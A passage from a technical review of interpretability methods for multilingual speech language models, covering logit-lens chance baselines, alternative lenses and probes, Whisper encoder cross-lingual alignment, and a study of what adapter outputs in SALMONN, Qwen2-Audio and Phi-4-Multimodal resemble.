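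A similar choice applies to layers. Layer-wise recall counts the words found at one particular layer. Cumulative recall up to layer *L* counts a word if it has appeared at any layer so far:

Recall@*k*(*L*) = share of words *w* whose target token is in the top *k* at some position *i* in *S*(*w*) and some layer *ℓ* ≤ *L*

*S*(*w*) is the set of positions aligned with *w*. Cumulative recall suits words that become readable at different depths, but it never falls, so it cannot show when a signal fades. It also treats a word that appears in only one layer the same as one that stays for ten. Sternberg and colleagues report both versions, and also how many consecutive layers each word stays in the top 10.

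Choosing the layers after seeing the results is another form of pooling, because the researcher has in effect searched every layer. Fan and colleagues chose layers 17 to 38 in advance, based on earlier work on text models.

### How often a random word appears by chance

Fan and colleagues take the best rank over all the audio positions and the 22 layers in that range. For a clip with 40 audio positions, they search 40 × 22 = 880 cells (combinations of position and layer).

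Suppose every token were equally likely to rank anywhere. A random word would be in the top 10 of one cell with probability 10 / 152,064, or about 0.0066%. If the cells were independent, the probability of finding it at least once would be:

1 − (1 − 10 / 152,064)^880 ≈ 5.6%

About one random word in 18 would therefore appear somewhere in the clip. Accepting four written forms of the word would raise the figure to about 21%.

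Neither assumption is realistic. Neighbouring cells are not independent, because each layer adds to the vector it receives and nearby positions cover similar sound. Accidental appearances therefore tend to cluster, so for the same average number of appearances, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives.

The assumption of equal likelihood causes a much larger error in the other direction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that in the text model GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the model's final output does. If a common word reaches the top 10 in 0.1% of cells regardless of the recording, the same formula gives a 59% chance of finding it there at least once in 880 cells. If the rate is 1%, it is almost certain to appear.

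This matters for an English pivot because English words are often the most common tokens in the training data. A search for "dog" and *Hund* in the same clip could find "dog" more often even if the model had represented neither. Fan and colleagues checked ten unrelated words, such as "banana" and "umbrella", and found that they filled only 0.12% of cells, far fewer than the correct answers did. But 0.12% of 880 cells is about one, so a rule that accepted any single cell could still count an unrelated word as found in many clips.

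### Frequency-matched distractors

The true chance rate depends on the word, the model and the pooling rule, so no formula gives it, but it can be measured with distractors. A distractor is an unrelated word that should not appear, searched for over the same positions and layers and with the same cut-off as the target. It should be about as common as the target, because a rare distractor would make the chance rate look too low.

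For each spoken word, Sternberg and colleagues draw 20 distractors from the same band of a word-frequency table, excluding all the words under test. If that band has too few words, they take some from neighbouring bands. The baseline is the distractors' average recall. With the latent lens, a method described below, one model's baseline was 6.3% on natural speech and 14.8% on short synthetic prompts, so a baseline from one set of recordings can't be used for another.

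If accidental hits are independent of real ones, the baseline also gives a rough way to correct recall for chance. With an observed recall *r* and a chance rate *c*, the share of words with a real signal is (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). For example, if the observed recall is 60% and the chance rate is 20%, 50% of words have a real signal.

A multilingual test needs separate distractors for each language. "Dog" should be compared with English words of similar frequency, and *perro* with Spanish ones. The distractors should also match the target in the number of accepted forms and, if only the first token counts, in how common that token is. Frequency in a text collection is only a rough guide to which tokens the lens tends to rank highly, so a closer comparison is with the readout for the same word in unrelated recordings, such as "dog" in clips about trains.

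If the target scores higher than the random distractors, the readout depends on the spoken word. That could be because of the word's sound or its meaning, since a random distractor shares neither with the target. To separate the two, a researcher would add distractors that sound like the target but mean something else, matched for frequency in the same way.

### Other ways to read the same hidden states

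The logit lens compares a hidden state with a set of reference vectors and reports the closest. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, point out that several other methods do the same with different references. The rest change the hidden state before the comparison, or train a classifier:

| Method | What it computes | What it needs | What it can miss | What it can invent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
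| Nearest input embedding | The vocabulary token whose input vector points in the most similar direction | The model's weights | Content that no longer resembles an input token | A nearest token for a vector that is close to none |
| Logit lens | The tokens favoured if the remaining layers added nothing | The model's weights | Content that later layers have yet to turn into words | Tokens that it favours for any input |
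| Tuned lens | The logit lens after a learned correction for each layer | Text and a short training run | A temporary phase in another language | Words of the output language that the layer did not yet favour |
| Latent lens | The most similar hidden states from written text | A stored collection of text states | Words absent from the collection | A language that only the collection supplied |
| Jacobian lens | The tokens that the state tends to make more likely, now or later | Unlabelled text and gradients | Content in early layers, or effects specific to one context | Possibly, words typical of the text used to fit it |
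| Linear probe | The most likely label under a trained classifier | Many aligned, labelled recordings | Words without a label | Information that the model never uses |

**Nearest input embedding.** This method suits the adapter's output, which enters the language model in place of written tokens. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues subtract the average of all token vectors from both the adapter's output vector and each token vector before measuring the angle between them. Otherwise, a component shared by the whole vocabulary could make every token look similar. The method is harder to justify in deeper layers, where the hidden state has moved away from the input space.

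**Tuned lens.** Belrose and colleagues replace *h* with *A* · *h* + *b* before applying the logit lens. They train a separate matrix *A* and vector *b* for each layer so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The tuned lens greatly reduced the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a version of the text model in SALMONN, with little loss.

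The tuned lens's training goal is a serious problem for a pivot test. If a middle layer holds "flower" and the final output is *flor*, the lens learns to turn "flower" into *flor*. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because it would "optimize away" the English phase they were looking for. Speech models are also not usually trained on their predictions at audio positions, so a lens trained there would learn to imitate outputs with no intended meaning. Training the lens on text positions avoids this, but requires assuming that the same correction holds for speech.

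The latent lens of Krojer and colleagues compares the hidden state at each image position with stored hidden states for nearly three million image captions and finds the closest ones. Across 15 models that accept images, 68% of positions gave an interpretable result, compared with 24% for the logit lens. The full collection of stored states took up about 26 gigabytes, but 1% of it worked nearly as well.

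Sternberg and colleagues adapted the idea to speech by averaging many written occurrences of each word into one vector per layer. Only languages in that text can appear in the readout, so with English text alone, every spoken French word would match an English one. A fair test would include the same words in every language being studied, with a similar number of examples for each. It should also compare audio vectors with text vectors from different layers, since Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors in early layers were closest to text vectors from the middle of the network.

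**Jacobian lens.** A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues' lens uses the average effect of a hidden state on the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones:

*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(*t*′, final) / ∂*h*(*t*, *ℓ*), over prompts and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

readout = softmax( *W* · norm( *J*(*ℓ*) · *h*(*i*, *ℓ*) ) )

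*U-Space* (2026) notes that the logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which *J*(*ℓ*) is the identity. Fitting the Jacobian lens requires no labels. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) fitted it on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText-2, leaving out the first 16 positions of each. The lens must be fitted separately for each model. *Silent Dissent* refitted it for an instruction-tuned Gemma model because the available lens had been fitted to the base version.

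Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that most of the measured effect falls on nearby positions or on a few influential ones. So although counting later positions seems well suited to speech, because the model writes its reply only after the audio has ended, the average may tell us little about a reply that comes much later. They also explain that the lens fails in early layers because it replaces all the remaining layers with one linear step, and the error grows with the number of layers replaced. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a text model, were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network.

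Yan and colleagues also proved that if hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian is the best linear predictor of the model's later final states, apart from a constant. The objection to the tuned lens may therefore apply here in a weaker form, since final states are close to the output language. WikiText is in English, so a lens fitted to it could favour English words. Fitting one lens on English and another on French, then comparing their readings of the same recording, would show how much the fitting language affects the results.

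**Linear probes.** Sternberg and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, for each layer on five million aligned speech positions. The possible outputs were the 10,000 most frequent tokens and the words under test. A probe can detect a word encoded in a direction that the unembedding matrix does not read, so a probe's failure to find a word is stronger evidence that the word is absent than a logit lens failure is.

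The probe's success is weaker evidence about language. If a researcher labels French recordings with English translations, the probe can learn to output "died" when the hidden state contains only the sound of *mort*, because that sound always has that label in the training data. Testing the probe on words that weren't in its training data would reveal this. The test could be run on a probe trained to predict a vector of meaning, but not on a classifier with one output per word, which has no output for a new word.

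## Checking what the speech encoder already shares across languages

Suppose the logit lens returns "died" at an audio position for *mort*. The language model may have linked the word to English in its own layers, or the speech encoder may already have produced similar vectors for *mort* and "died". In the second case, the lens only shows a similarity that was already in the language model's input. Testing the encoder first therefore makes sense.

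An encoder can give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages without favouring any language. It can also favour English, so that the vectors for French and Chinese recordings are both closer to those for English recordings than to each other. Most studies measure shared meaning, and few directly test whether the encoder favours English.

### What Whisper's encoder learned from

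Whisper's training gives some reason to expect both. Radford and colleagues collected recordings with transcripts from the internet and used automatic tools to identify the language of each recording and transcript. When the two languages differed, they kept the pair only if the transcript was in English, and used it as an example of translation into English. These pairs and the English recordings make up about 83% of the training hours, all with English text.

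The detector mistakenly labelled a large amount of English speech as Welsh, so most of the 9,000 hours of supposed Welsh translation were English recordings with English captions.

In Whisper, only the decoder receives the token that selects transcription or translation, so the encoder's vectors for the French sentence must allow the decoder to write either *il est mort* or "he died". Training on translation rewards the encoder for capturing meaning that can be expressed in English, while training on transcription also rewards it for keeping distinctions that English lacks, such as *tu* and *vous*.

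Many audio-conditioned language models inherit the results of this training, including SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and the more recent Voxtral-Mini. According to *Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026), Voxtral-Mini joins an encoder based on Whisper Large v3 to the text model Ministral-3B.

### Reading the encoder through its own decoder

The logit lens does not work directly on Whisper's encoder, because no residual stream connects the encoder to the output vocabulary. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, used the trained decoder instead:

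1. Run the encoder on a recording and save the vectors after layer *i*.
2. Apply the normalisation that normally follows the last encoder layer.
3. Give the result to the decoder in place of the encoder's usual output.
4. Let the decoder write a complete text.

DecoderLens(recording, *i*) = decoder( norm( encoder vectors after layer *i* ) )

The experiments used three sizes of Whisper and 100 sentences in each of nine languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Dutch, Japanese, Arabic, Persian and Turkish. The largest model, Whisper-medium, has 24 encoder layers. For an English recording of "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy", the decoder produced no text from the first seven layers. From layers 8 to 14 it produced unrelated words, such as "tornado", and long repetitive sentences. From layer 15 it produced nearly the whole sentence, but with "not news"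 instead of "not in use", and at layer 21 this error was gone. Most recordings in all nine languages followed a similar pattern.

The error rate fell at earlier layers for transcription than for translation into English. This suggests that the encoder makes the words available first and adds what the decoder needs for translation later. However, the error rate counts differences from a single reference text, so it also penalises correct translations that are worded differently.

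DecoderLens cannot show whether the encoder leans towards English, because the language and task tokens given to the decoder determine the output language. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Speech Translation*, found that Whisper produced English when given the translation token, even with the language token set to Chinese. When they used the transcription token instead, Whisper translated French speech into Chinese, though not very well. It had no training on that task, so the encoder's vectors must carry some meaning that the decoder can express in a language other than English.

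Fluent output is also weak evidence of what an encoder layer contains. In a separate experiment on logic problems, Langedijk and colleagues fed random noise to a decoder, and it still produced answers in the correct format. If the output is empty, the layer may still contain information, as is also true with the logit lens.

### Finding the same sentence in another language

Ma and colleagues also compared the encoder's vectors directly, without using the decoder. They took a recording in one language and searched about 430 recordings in another for the one with the most similar vectors. The match counted as a success if both recordings had the same meaning. Random guessing would succeed 0.2% of the time.

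Their similarity score, SeqSim, allows for differences in word order. For each vector in recording *X*, it finds the most similar vector anywhere in recording *Y* and averages these best matches to give *A*. It then does the same from *Y* to *X* to give *B*, and combines the two:

SeqSim = 2*AB* / (*A* + *B*)

Whisper Large v2 gave these success rates, with the language of the first recording on the left and the language searched along the top:

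| | English | French | German | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | | 80.0% | 80.0% | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| **French** | 73.2% | | 64.8% | 42.0% | 48.1% |
| **German** | 70.4% | 62.2% | | 42.7% | 48.1% |
| **Chinese** | 26.5% | 25.4% | 19.0% | | 43.2% |
| **Japanese** | 18.1% | 22.3% | 16.4% | 35.2% | |

The other languages are not all closest to English, so English does not look like a hub for them. The English column has the highest figure in the French and German rows, but Chinese and Japanese recordings match each other far better than they match English ones. In a second test, on Bible readings, Romanian recordings matched French and Spanish ones about 85% of the time and English ones 65.5%. Similar sounds could explain part of this, because Romanian, French and Spanish have many related words and Japanese has borrowed many words from Chinese.

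The last encoder layer, which feeds the adapter, gave the best results. The success rate from English to French was 80.0% for Whisper Large v2, the version in SALMONN, but 59.9% for Whisper Large v3, the starting point for the encoder in Qwen2-Audio. Ma and colleagues suspect that the lower score comes from the four million hours of machine-labelled recordings added to v3's training data.

### Separating sound from meaning

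The name of the city Goma sounds nearly the same in English, Italian and Chinese, so a search for the translation of a sentence about Goma could succeed by matching the name. Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues removed such clues in *Languages in Multilingual Speech Foundation Models Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025). They paired English, French and German with Chinese and Japanese, filtered out sentences with proper nouns, and had speakers of the languages remove any remaining sentence pairs with words that sounded alike. This left between 67 and 110 sentences per language pair.

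The success rate from English to Chinese barely changed, from 42.2% on the full set to 41.6%. It fell from 30.0% to 24.8% from Chinese to English, and from 47.5% to 22.1% from English to Japanese. If the search also covered only the smaller set, chance would be about 1% and the task would be easier, so these figures would understate the importance of sound. Even so, most results were well above chance, which is good evidence that the encoder captures some meaning across languages.

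The filtered sentences also give a fairer test of whether English acts as a hub. Chinese recordings matched French ones 25.5% of the time and English ones 24.8%, while Japanese recordings matched French ones 18.1% of the time and English ones 7.8%. These results don't suggest that English has an advantage. French may not have one either, because the sets are small and contain different sentences.

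Single words gave a different result. When Shim and colleagues compared one-second clips of words in seven languages, Whisper's vectors were more similar for words from different languages that sounded alike than for those that meant the same. They suggest that a short clip gives the encoder too little context to identify the meaning. An isolated recording of *chien* is therefore a poor test for a pivot, since the encoder is more likely to match the word by sound than it would be if the word were in a sentence.

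Shim and colleagues used DecoderLens on Whisper Large v2, which has 32 encoder layers, to see how sound and meaning change with depth. When they stopped the encoder early during translation, the decoder sometimes chose a wrong word that sounded like the original. They reasoned that earlier layers might therefore be better for spelling out languages that Whisper does not support, and tested this on seven languages they listed as unsupported.

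Skipping the last three layers reduced the character error rate from 36.7% to 16.2% in Cebuano and from 35.0% to 24.7% in Javanese. Irish and Kyrgyz also improved, but the best error rate for Kyrgyz was still 100%. The error rates for Kabuverdianu and Asturian changed by less than one percentage point, and Sorani Kurdish did not improve.

These gains fit the idea that the last layers lose some detail about sound. But on the recordings used to choose the layer, the error rate for Cebuano was 12.6% with or without skipping three layers. A simpler explanation may be that some of the large gain on the test recordings came from stopping a few runaway outputs, in which the decoder writes far more text than the speaker said.

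### The effect of training on translation

Shim and colleagues next asked whether training on translation causes languages to align. Whisper's multilingual training combined transcription with translation, so they turned to two OWSM models, which researchers built from public data to reproduce Whisper's approach. The two have the same size and design, but only one had translation data. On the full set of sentences, they scored as follows:

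| Search | Trained with translation | Trained without translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 85.7% | 67.2% |
| English to German | 82.9% | 64.4% |
| French to German | 48.5% | 44.5% |
| English to Chinese | 27.2% | 1.6% |
| Chinese to Japanese | 30.9% | 0.9% |

The models also differ in how much speech they were trained on, which makes the collapse for Chinese and Japanese less decisive than it looks. *OWSM v3.1* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model with translation was trained on 180,000 hours of data, including 16,000 hours of Chinese and 18,900 of Japanese for transcription. The other was trained on 70,000 hours and none of the large collections devoted to those two languages. It may have failed because it was trained on too little Chinese and Japanese.

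The European languages make a better comparison because both models were trained on a large collection of European audiobooks. The model trained without translation data did 10 to 19 percentage points worse on searches between English and French or German, in either direction, but only 3 to 4 points worse on searches between French and German. Training on translation may have strengthened links with English more than links between other languages. This is the best sign in these studies that English has a special role in an encoder, though the difference in training data could explain some of the effect.

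It still does not show the effect of training on translation *into* English, because OWSM's translation data is mostly from English into other languages. The data includes 14,000 hours of English speech paired with German text, but only 200 hours of German speech paired with English text.

In *Wave to Interlingua*, Abdullah, Shaik and Klakow (2024) studied a model that does translate into English. Its 24-layer encoder, XLS-R, first learned from untranscribed speech in 128 languages. The developers then trained the model to translate speech in 21 languages into English, without giving it transcripts in the original languages.

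Before the translation training, the encoder matched sentences across languages very poorly. Afterwards it did better from layer 9 onwards, and the success rate rose sharply again at the adapter between the encoder and the decoder. This suggests that training on English text alone can bring the representations of other languages closer together. However, all six pairs tested were European languages, and the experiment did not control for similar-sounding words. None of the pairs included English, so the experiment cannot show whether the German and French representations converged on a neutral point or on one close to English.

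### Language identity remains in the vectors

Abdullah and colleagues found that a speech encoder kept information about the speaker's language even after it was trained to turn every language into English. A linear classifier identified the language more accurately after the translation training than before, and it did best on the last layer, at 88.6%. It reached 83.4% using only the vector from the middle of the recording. Related languages still moved closer together, with Spanish, Catalan, Portuguese, Italian and French forming one cluster in the last layer.

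Whisper's encoder also keeps information about which language is being spoken. In *Code-Switching Detection via Language-Selective Dimensions in Speech Foundation Models*, Chi, Aldeneh and colleagues (2026) looked for recordings in which a speaker switches between English and another language. They used the 768-number vectors from layer 8 of Whisper-small's 12-layer encoder. From recordings that each contained only one language, they picked the 8 numbers that best separated the two languages. Tracking those 8 numbers through a recording detected switches slightly better than a classifier that used the whole vector.

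Some of the same numbers in the encoder's vectors separated many pairs of languages. The most common one was among the eight that best separated the two languages in 55% of 105 pairs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. An encoder can therefore represent the language in one part of a vector and shared meaning in another. If the adapter preserves both, the language model could still distinguish French *mort* from English "died" even where their meanings overlap.

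### From the encoder into the language model

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?*, extended the comparison to the language model. They tested three models on spoken and written versions of the same sentences in 30 languages. For one of the models, SALMONN, they started from the output of the frozen audio encoders. Translations were generally less similar to each other in speech than in text, except in SALMONN's first layers. They attribute the lower similarity in speech to differences in voices, speaking speeds and recording conditions.

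SALMONN usually represented a written sentence more like its written translation in at least one other language than like a recording of the same sentence. Speech and text representations became more similar in deeper layers, then slightly less similar near the end. SALMONN's adapter, a window-level Q-Former, narrowed the gap between speech and text slightly for widely used languages but hardly at all for those with little training data. A pivot that appears for written French may therefore not appear for spoken French, and is even less likely to appear for a spoken language with few recordings.

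Lee and colleagues measured similarity with SVCCA, which ignores differences that a linear transformation could remove. Two languages can therefore score highly while their vectors point in different directions, and the logit lens could then return different words for them. Lee and colleagues also averaged the scores over all pairs of languages, so their results do not show whether English was closer to the other languages than those languages were to each other.

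For a model with a separate encoder, a researcher can run the sentence search on the vectors before and after the adapter, using recordings without names or shared words. If the French vectors already match the English ones much better than they match those of other languages, English words in the language model's middle layers are weaker evidence that the language model created the link between French and English.

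In an encoder-free model, the same test has to be run on the early layers. Harwath and colleagues found that the audio vectors in Gemma 4 12B most closely reflected speech sounds at layer 8 and words at layer 9, before moving towards sentence meaning. In the smaller version of Inkling, the peaks for sounds and words were at layers 7 and 9. English words that the lens shows around those layers could therefore come from the stage that recognises speech.

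## Reading the adapter output: transcription, translation or English sound-alikes

An adapter vector takes the place of a written token's vector, so a researcher can look up which token each stretch of speech most resembles. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues did this for twelve languages. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether non-English speech reaches a language model in an English form.

They concluded that the adapters in SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio mostly pass on the meaning of the speech in English, while the one in Phi-4-Multimodal passes on its sound, spelled out in pieces of English words. They suspect the difference comes from how the speech encoders were trained. The Whisper encoders in SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio were trained on translation as well as transcription, whereas Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder was trained only on transcription.

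### The recordings and the four tests

The researchers drew 1,000 recordings at random for each language. English and French came from FLEURS, a collection of read sentences. Chinese, Dutch, Hindi, Indonesian, Korean, Romanian, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Yorùbá came from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. Whisper was trained on all twelve languages, but of these, Phi-4-Multimodal officially supports only English, French and Chinese.

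The study lists English, Chinese, German and Japanese as SALMONN's training languages. In *SALMONN*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe a narrower mix, in which all the transcribed speech was English and the only translation task paired English speech with Chinese text. SALMONN's adapter was therefore trained on little or no speech in eleven of the twelve languages.

For each adapter vector, the researchers found the token with the nearest input embedding:

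nearest token = the token *i* with the highest cos(*q* − *m*, *E*(*i*) − *m*)

Here *q* is the adapter vector, *E*(*i*) is the input vector of token *i*, and *m* is the average of all token vectors. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), the model uses one table for both its input vectors and its unembedding matrix. The search in Phi-4-Multimodal is therefore close to applying the logit lens before the first layer.

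The researchers used Google Translate to identify the language of each token. For each spoken language, they translated the transcripts into the three most common token languages and used an alignment program to match each spoken word with its translation. They then applied four tests in order, stopping at the first one that the word passed:

1. **Transcription:** one of the word's nearest tokens is exactly the spoken word.
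2. **Translation:** one of them is exactly the matching word in a translation.
3. **Related meaning:** a token's similarity to the spoken word reaches about 0.54.
4. **Transliteration:** the tokens together contain more than half of the word's speech sounds, in the right order.

The third test uses MUSE, a set of word vectors that places words from 30 languages in a shared space. The researchers chose the threshold by comparing MUSE with SimLex-999, a list of English word pairs that people rated for similarity. When MUSE did not include a language, they compared the token with the English translation of the spoken word instead. The fourth test uses Epitran, a program that converts spelling into phones, or individual speech sounds.

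### The French sentence, word by word

The study works through *il est mort à Osaka mardi* as an example. Its printed walkthrough appears to swap the translations and the tokens from *mort* onwards, but a diagram in the study makes the intended order clear:

| Spoken word | English translation | Nearest tokens | Similarity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *il* | he | "щë", "him" | 0.68 | Related meaning |
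| *est* | None | "him" | 0.17 | Unclear |
| *mort* | died | "him", "died" | Not needed | Translation |
| *à* | in | "died", a comma | 0.07 | Unclear |
| *Osaka* | Osaka | A comma, "cal" | 0.14 and 0.12 | Unclear |
| *mardi* | Tuesday | "Sunday" | 0.74 | Related meaning |

Several tokens span more than one word, as expected from SALMONN's long vectors. Four of the six different tokens are English, but only "died" is an exact translation.

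"Sunday" has the highest similarity score in the sentence, although it is the wrong day. Word vectors place the days of the week close together because their names appear in similar contexts. The related-meaning verdict therefore shows that a token is on the right topic, not that the model could recover the right word from it.

*Osaka* fails all four tests. The token "cal" is unrelated to the city and contains at most two of the name's five sounds in order. Yet Osaka is the answer to *où est-il mort ?*, so to answer correctly, a model would need information that cannot be read from the nearest tokens.

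### Mostly English tokens, with different content

More than 90% of SALMONN's nearest tokens were English for every language tested. The English share in Phi-4-Multimodal was also above 90%. Qwen2-Audio also had many English tokens, but a significant share were Chinese, whichever language the speaker used.

The verdicts separated the models more clearly. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio produced translations across the languages, including ones that their developers had not covered when training them to follow instructions. Qwen2-Audio also produced more exact transcriptions than SALMONN. Phi-4-Multimodal produced far fewer translations, and most of its classifiable words passed only the sound test. The study gives these examples of transliteration:

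| Model | Spoken word | Nearest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | French *possible* | "es", "PO'", "ce'", "ce", "base" |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | French *mari* (husband) | "mixtures", "aris", "ari" |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Italian *desiderio* (wish) | "desider", "tidal", "ir", "ial", "aria", "ior", "io" |
| SALMONN | Yorùbá *láti* (from) | "laptop", "anticip" |
| Qwen2-Audio | French *vivez* (live) | 文本, 百万, "v", "Ave", "v", "ue", "es", 仓储, ベス |

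The Chinese tokens for *vivez* mean "text", "million" and "warehousing", so they provide no evidence about a Chinese pivot. Chinese tokens can also appear because of their sound. In *Bridging the Modality Gap*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a speech recogniser that pulls each adapter vector towards the language model's vocabulary. They trained it only on English speech, but when they played it "Tourism is becoming more popular in Burkina Faso", the nearest tokens included 菲 and 尔, which sound like "fay" and "er".

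A text model's token vectors carry information about pronunciation, probably because text contains rhymes, misspellings and pronunciation guides. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025), a linear probe predicted the correct phones for about 96% of single-token words from their vectors in Llama 3.2. The same kind of probe still reached 42% on randomly generated vectors.

### What the probes found

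The nearest token captures only part of a vector, so Ògúnrèmí and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify phones and words. They averaged the vectors within each phone or word and compared the adapter's output with the encoder's.

For a third measure, the researchers tested for meaning with SpokenSTS, a set of spoken English sentences. They averaged each sentence's vectors, measured how similar the averages were for pairs of sentences, and compared the resulting ranking of pairs with the ranking from people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

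| Vectors | Phone accuracy | Word accuracy | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN, Whisper encoder | 84.3% | 52.9% | 0.47 |
| SALMONN, adapter | 69.7% | 38.8% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2-Audio, encoder | 84.3% | 78.3% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2-Audio, adapter | 74.2% | 69.7% | 0.13 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, encoder | 30.8% | 12.3% | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, adapter | 32.4% | 32.3% | 0.54 |

In SALMONN, phones and words become harder to identify at the adapter while the meaning score rises, which fits an adapter that passes on meaning. The other models' results fit the token readings less well. Phi-4-Multimodal's meaning score rises from 0.21 to 0.54, far above Qwen2-Audio's 0.13, although Phi-4-Multimodal's tokens are supposed to represent sound and Qwen2-Audio's are supposed to represent meaning. The probes' phone accuracy on Phi-4-Multimodal's adapter is also less than half their accuracy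 on either of the other two.

The rise to 0.54 does not prove that Phi-4-Multimodal's adapter represents meaning. Sentences with similar meanings often share words, so vectors that only identified words would also score well. Word accuracy also rose by 20 percentage points at the same adapter. Qwen2-Audio's low score could be due to a poor measure. If all its sentence averages share a large common component, they will look similar whatever the sentences mean. The study removed such a component before searching for the nearest tokens but does not describe doing so here.

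The phone results also warrant some caution, because 69.7% accuracy is surprisingly high when one SALMONN adapter vector covers three or four phones. Phones that fall entirely within the same vector must receive the same prediction.

### Transcribing the same recordings

The researchers then asked each model to transcribe the recordings. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100%. Each cell below gives the error rate, followed by the share of outputs in the speaker's language:

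| Language | SALMONN | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43% / 80% | 15% / 100% | 27% / 100% |
| French | 92% / 12% | 20% / 97% | 22% / 100% |
| Chinese | 272% / 37% | 41% / 42% | 50% / 97% |
| Korean | 137% / 0% | 61% / 92% | 121% / 0% |
| Indonesian | 122% / 0% | 66% / 62% | 125% / 13% |
| Dutch | 100% / 1% | 92% / 11% | 102% / 1% |
| Romanian | 102% / 0% | 114% / 9% | 106% / 4% |
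| Turkish | 134% / 0% | 133% / 22% | 140% / 6% |
| Hindi | 110% / 0% | 99% / 11% | 104% / 0% |
| Tamil | 165% / 0% | 135% / 0% | 126% / 0% |
| Yorùbá | 182% / 11% | 115% / 5% | 111% / 0% |
| Thai | 346% / 0% | 414% / 1% | 422% / 0% |

The figures for Thai and Chinese are hard to interpret because neither language normally puts spaces between words.

Some of the failed transcriptions were coherent translations. French *ne marche plus* became "no longer works", with the word order adjusted for English. The models also translated French into Chinese, and Indonesian into Arabic, so they had access to some of the meaning even when they did not follow the instruction to transcribe. The Indonesian-to-Arabic cases would be a good test of whether the models work through English, since neither language is English, but the study does not report their nearest tokens separately.

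Microsoft measured much lower error rates on FLEURS. Phi-4-Multimodal had error rates of 3.4% for English and 4.4% for French, and Qwen2-Audio had 5.3% and 9.0%. Different prompts or scoring rules for punctuation could explain some of the gap. Neither would affect the nearest tokens, because the adapter processes only the audio, but a fault in preparing the audio would.

### The words that fit no category

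The four tests classified at most about half of the words, depending on the model and language. For the rest, the researchers found no meaningful relation between the word and its tokens. The finding that an adapter mostly translates therefore applies only to the classified words.

The 90% figure for English is different because it includes tokens such as "cal" that match neither the sound nor the meaning of the word. Some of this share might come from the vocabulary. If most tokens look English, even random vectors will often land near an English one, and the study reports no random-vector baseline. This explanation is less likely for Phi-4-Multimodal, because Microsoft expanded its vocabulary to 200,064 tokens to support more languages.

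The unclassified words may still reach the language model in a usable form. Yang, Chen and colleagues also examined an ordinary recogniser without the added pull towards the vocabulary. For the sentence about Burkina Faso, the tokens nearest its adapter output were mostly irrelevant, including Chinese characters and fragments of program code. Yet the recogniser transcribed "is becoming more popular in" correctly, and its error rate on a standard English test was only 3.78%. This is one sentence from one small model, but it shows that a language model can use an adapter vector with no sensible nearest token.

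This is easier if training also changes the language model, because the model can then learn to process speech vectors that don't resemble written tokens. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues describe the language models in Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal as frozen, but the developers' reports differ. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the language model's weights as trainable and names the text model as Qwen-7B rather than Qwen2 7B. Microsoft froze the original weights of Phi-4-Mini but added 460 million trainable parameters throughout its layers.

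### How the tests favour some verdicts

The order of the tests matters when a token matches a word in both sound and meaning, as "water" does for Dutch *water* and "flower" does for French *fleur*. "Water" would count as a transcription and "flower" as a translation, whether the adapter had matched the sound or the meaning.

Shared vocabulary could therefore inflate the number of translations for French, Dutch and Romanian. It is a weaker explanation for Tamil, Thai or Korean, which share fewer words with English, mostly recent loanwords. Since translations appeared across the languages, the main finding for SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio probably holds despite this objection. The order of the tests biases the results against the finding for Phi-4-Multimodal, because a word reaches the sound test only after failing the others.

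The transcription rule, which requires a single token to match the entire word, is more likely to distort Phi-4-Multimodal's result. A word that the vocabulary splits into several tokens can never pass, even if the adapter produces every token correctly. For example, the tokens "desider" and "io" spell the Italian word *desiderio*, but the study counts them as transliteration. Some of the supposed English sound-alikes may therefore be ordinary transcriptions split across tokens. Joining neighbouring tokens before testing for transcription would help separate the two, as would looking only at Thai, Tamil or Korean, where a transcription and an English sound-alike use different scripts.

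The sound test also needs a chance baseline, especially for short words. The study's text requires more than half of a word's phones, but its diagram requires at least half and accepts *vivez* with two out of four. Suppose a word has two different phones, its nearest tokens contain ten, and each of those ten is equally likely to be any of 40 phones. The probability that at least one of the word's phones appears is:

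1 − (38 / 40)^10 ≈ 40%

If both must appear in order, the probability drops to about 2.5%. Real phones are not equally common, so words made of common sounds would pass by chance more often.

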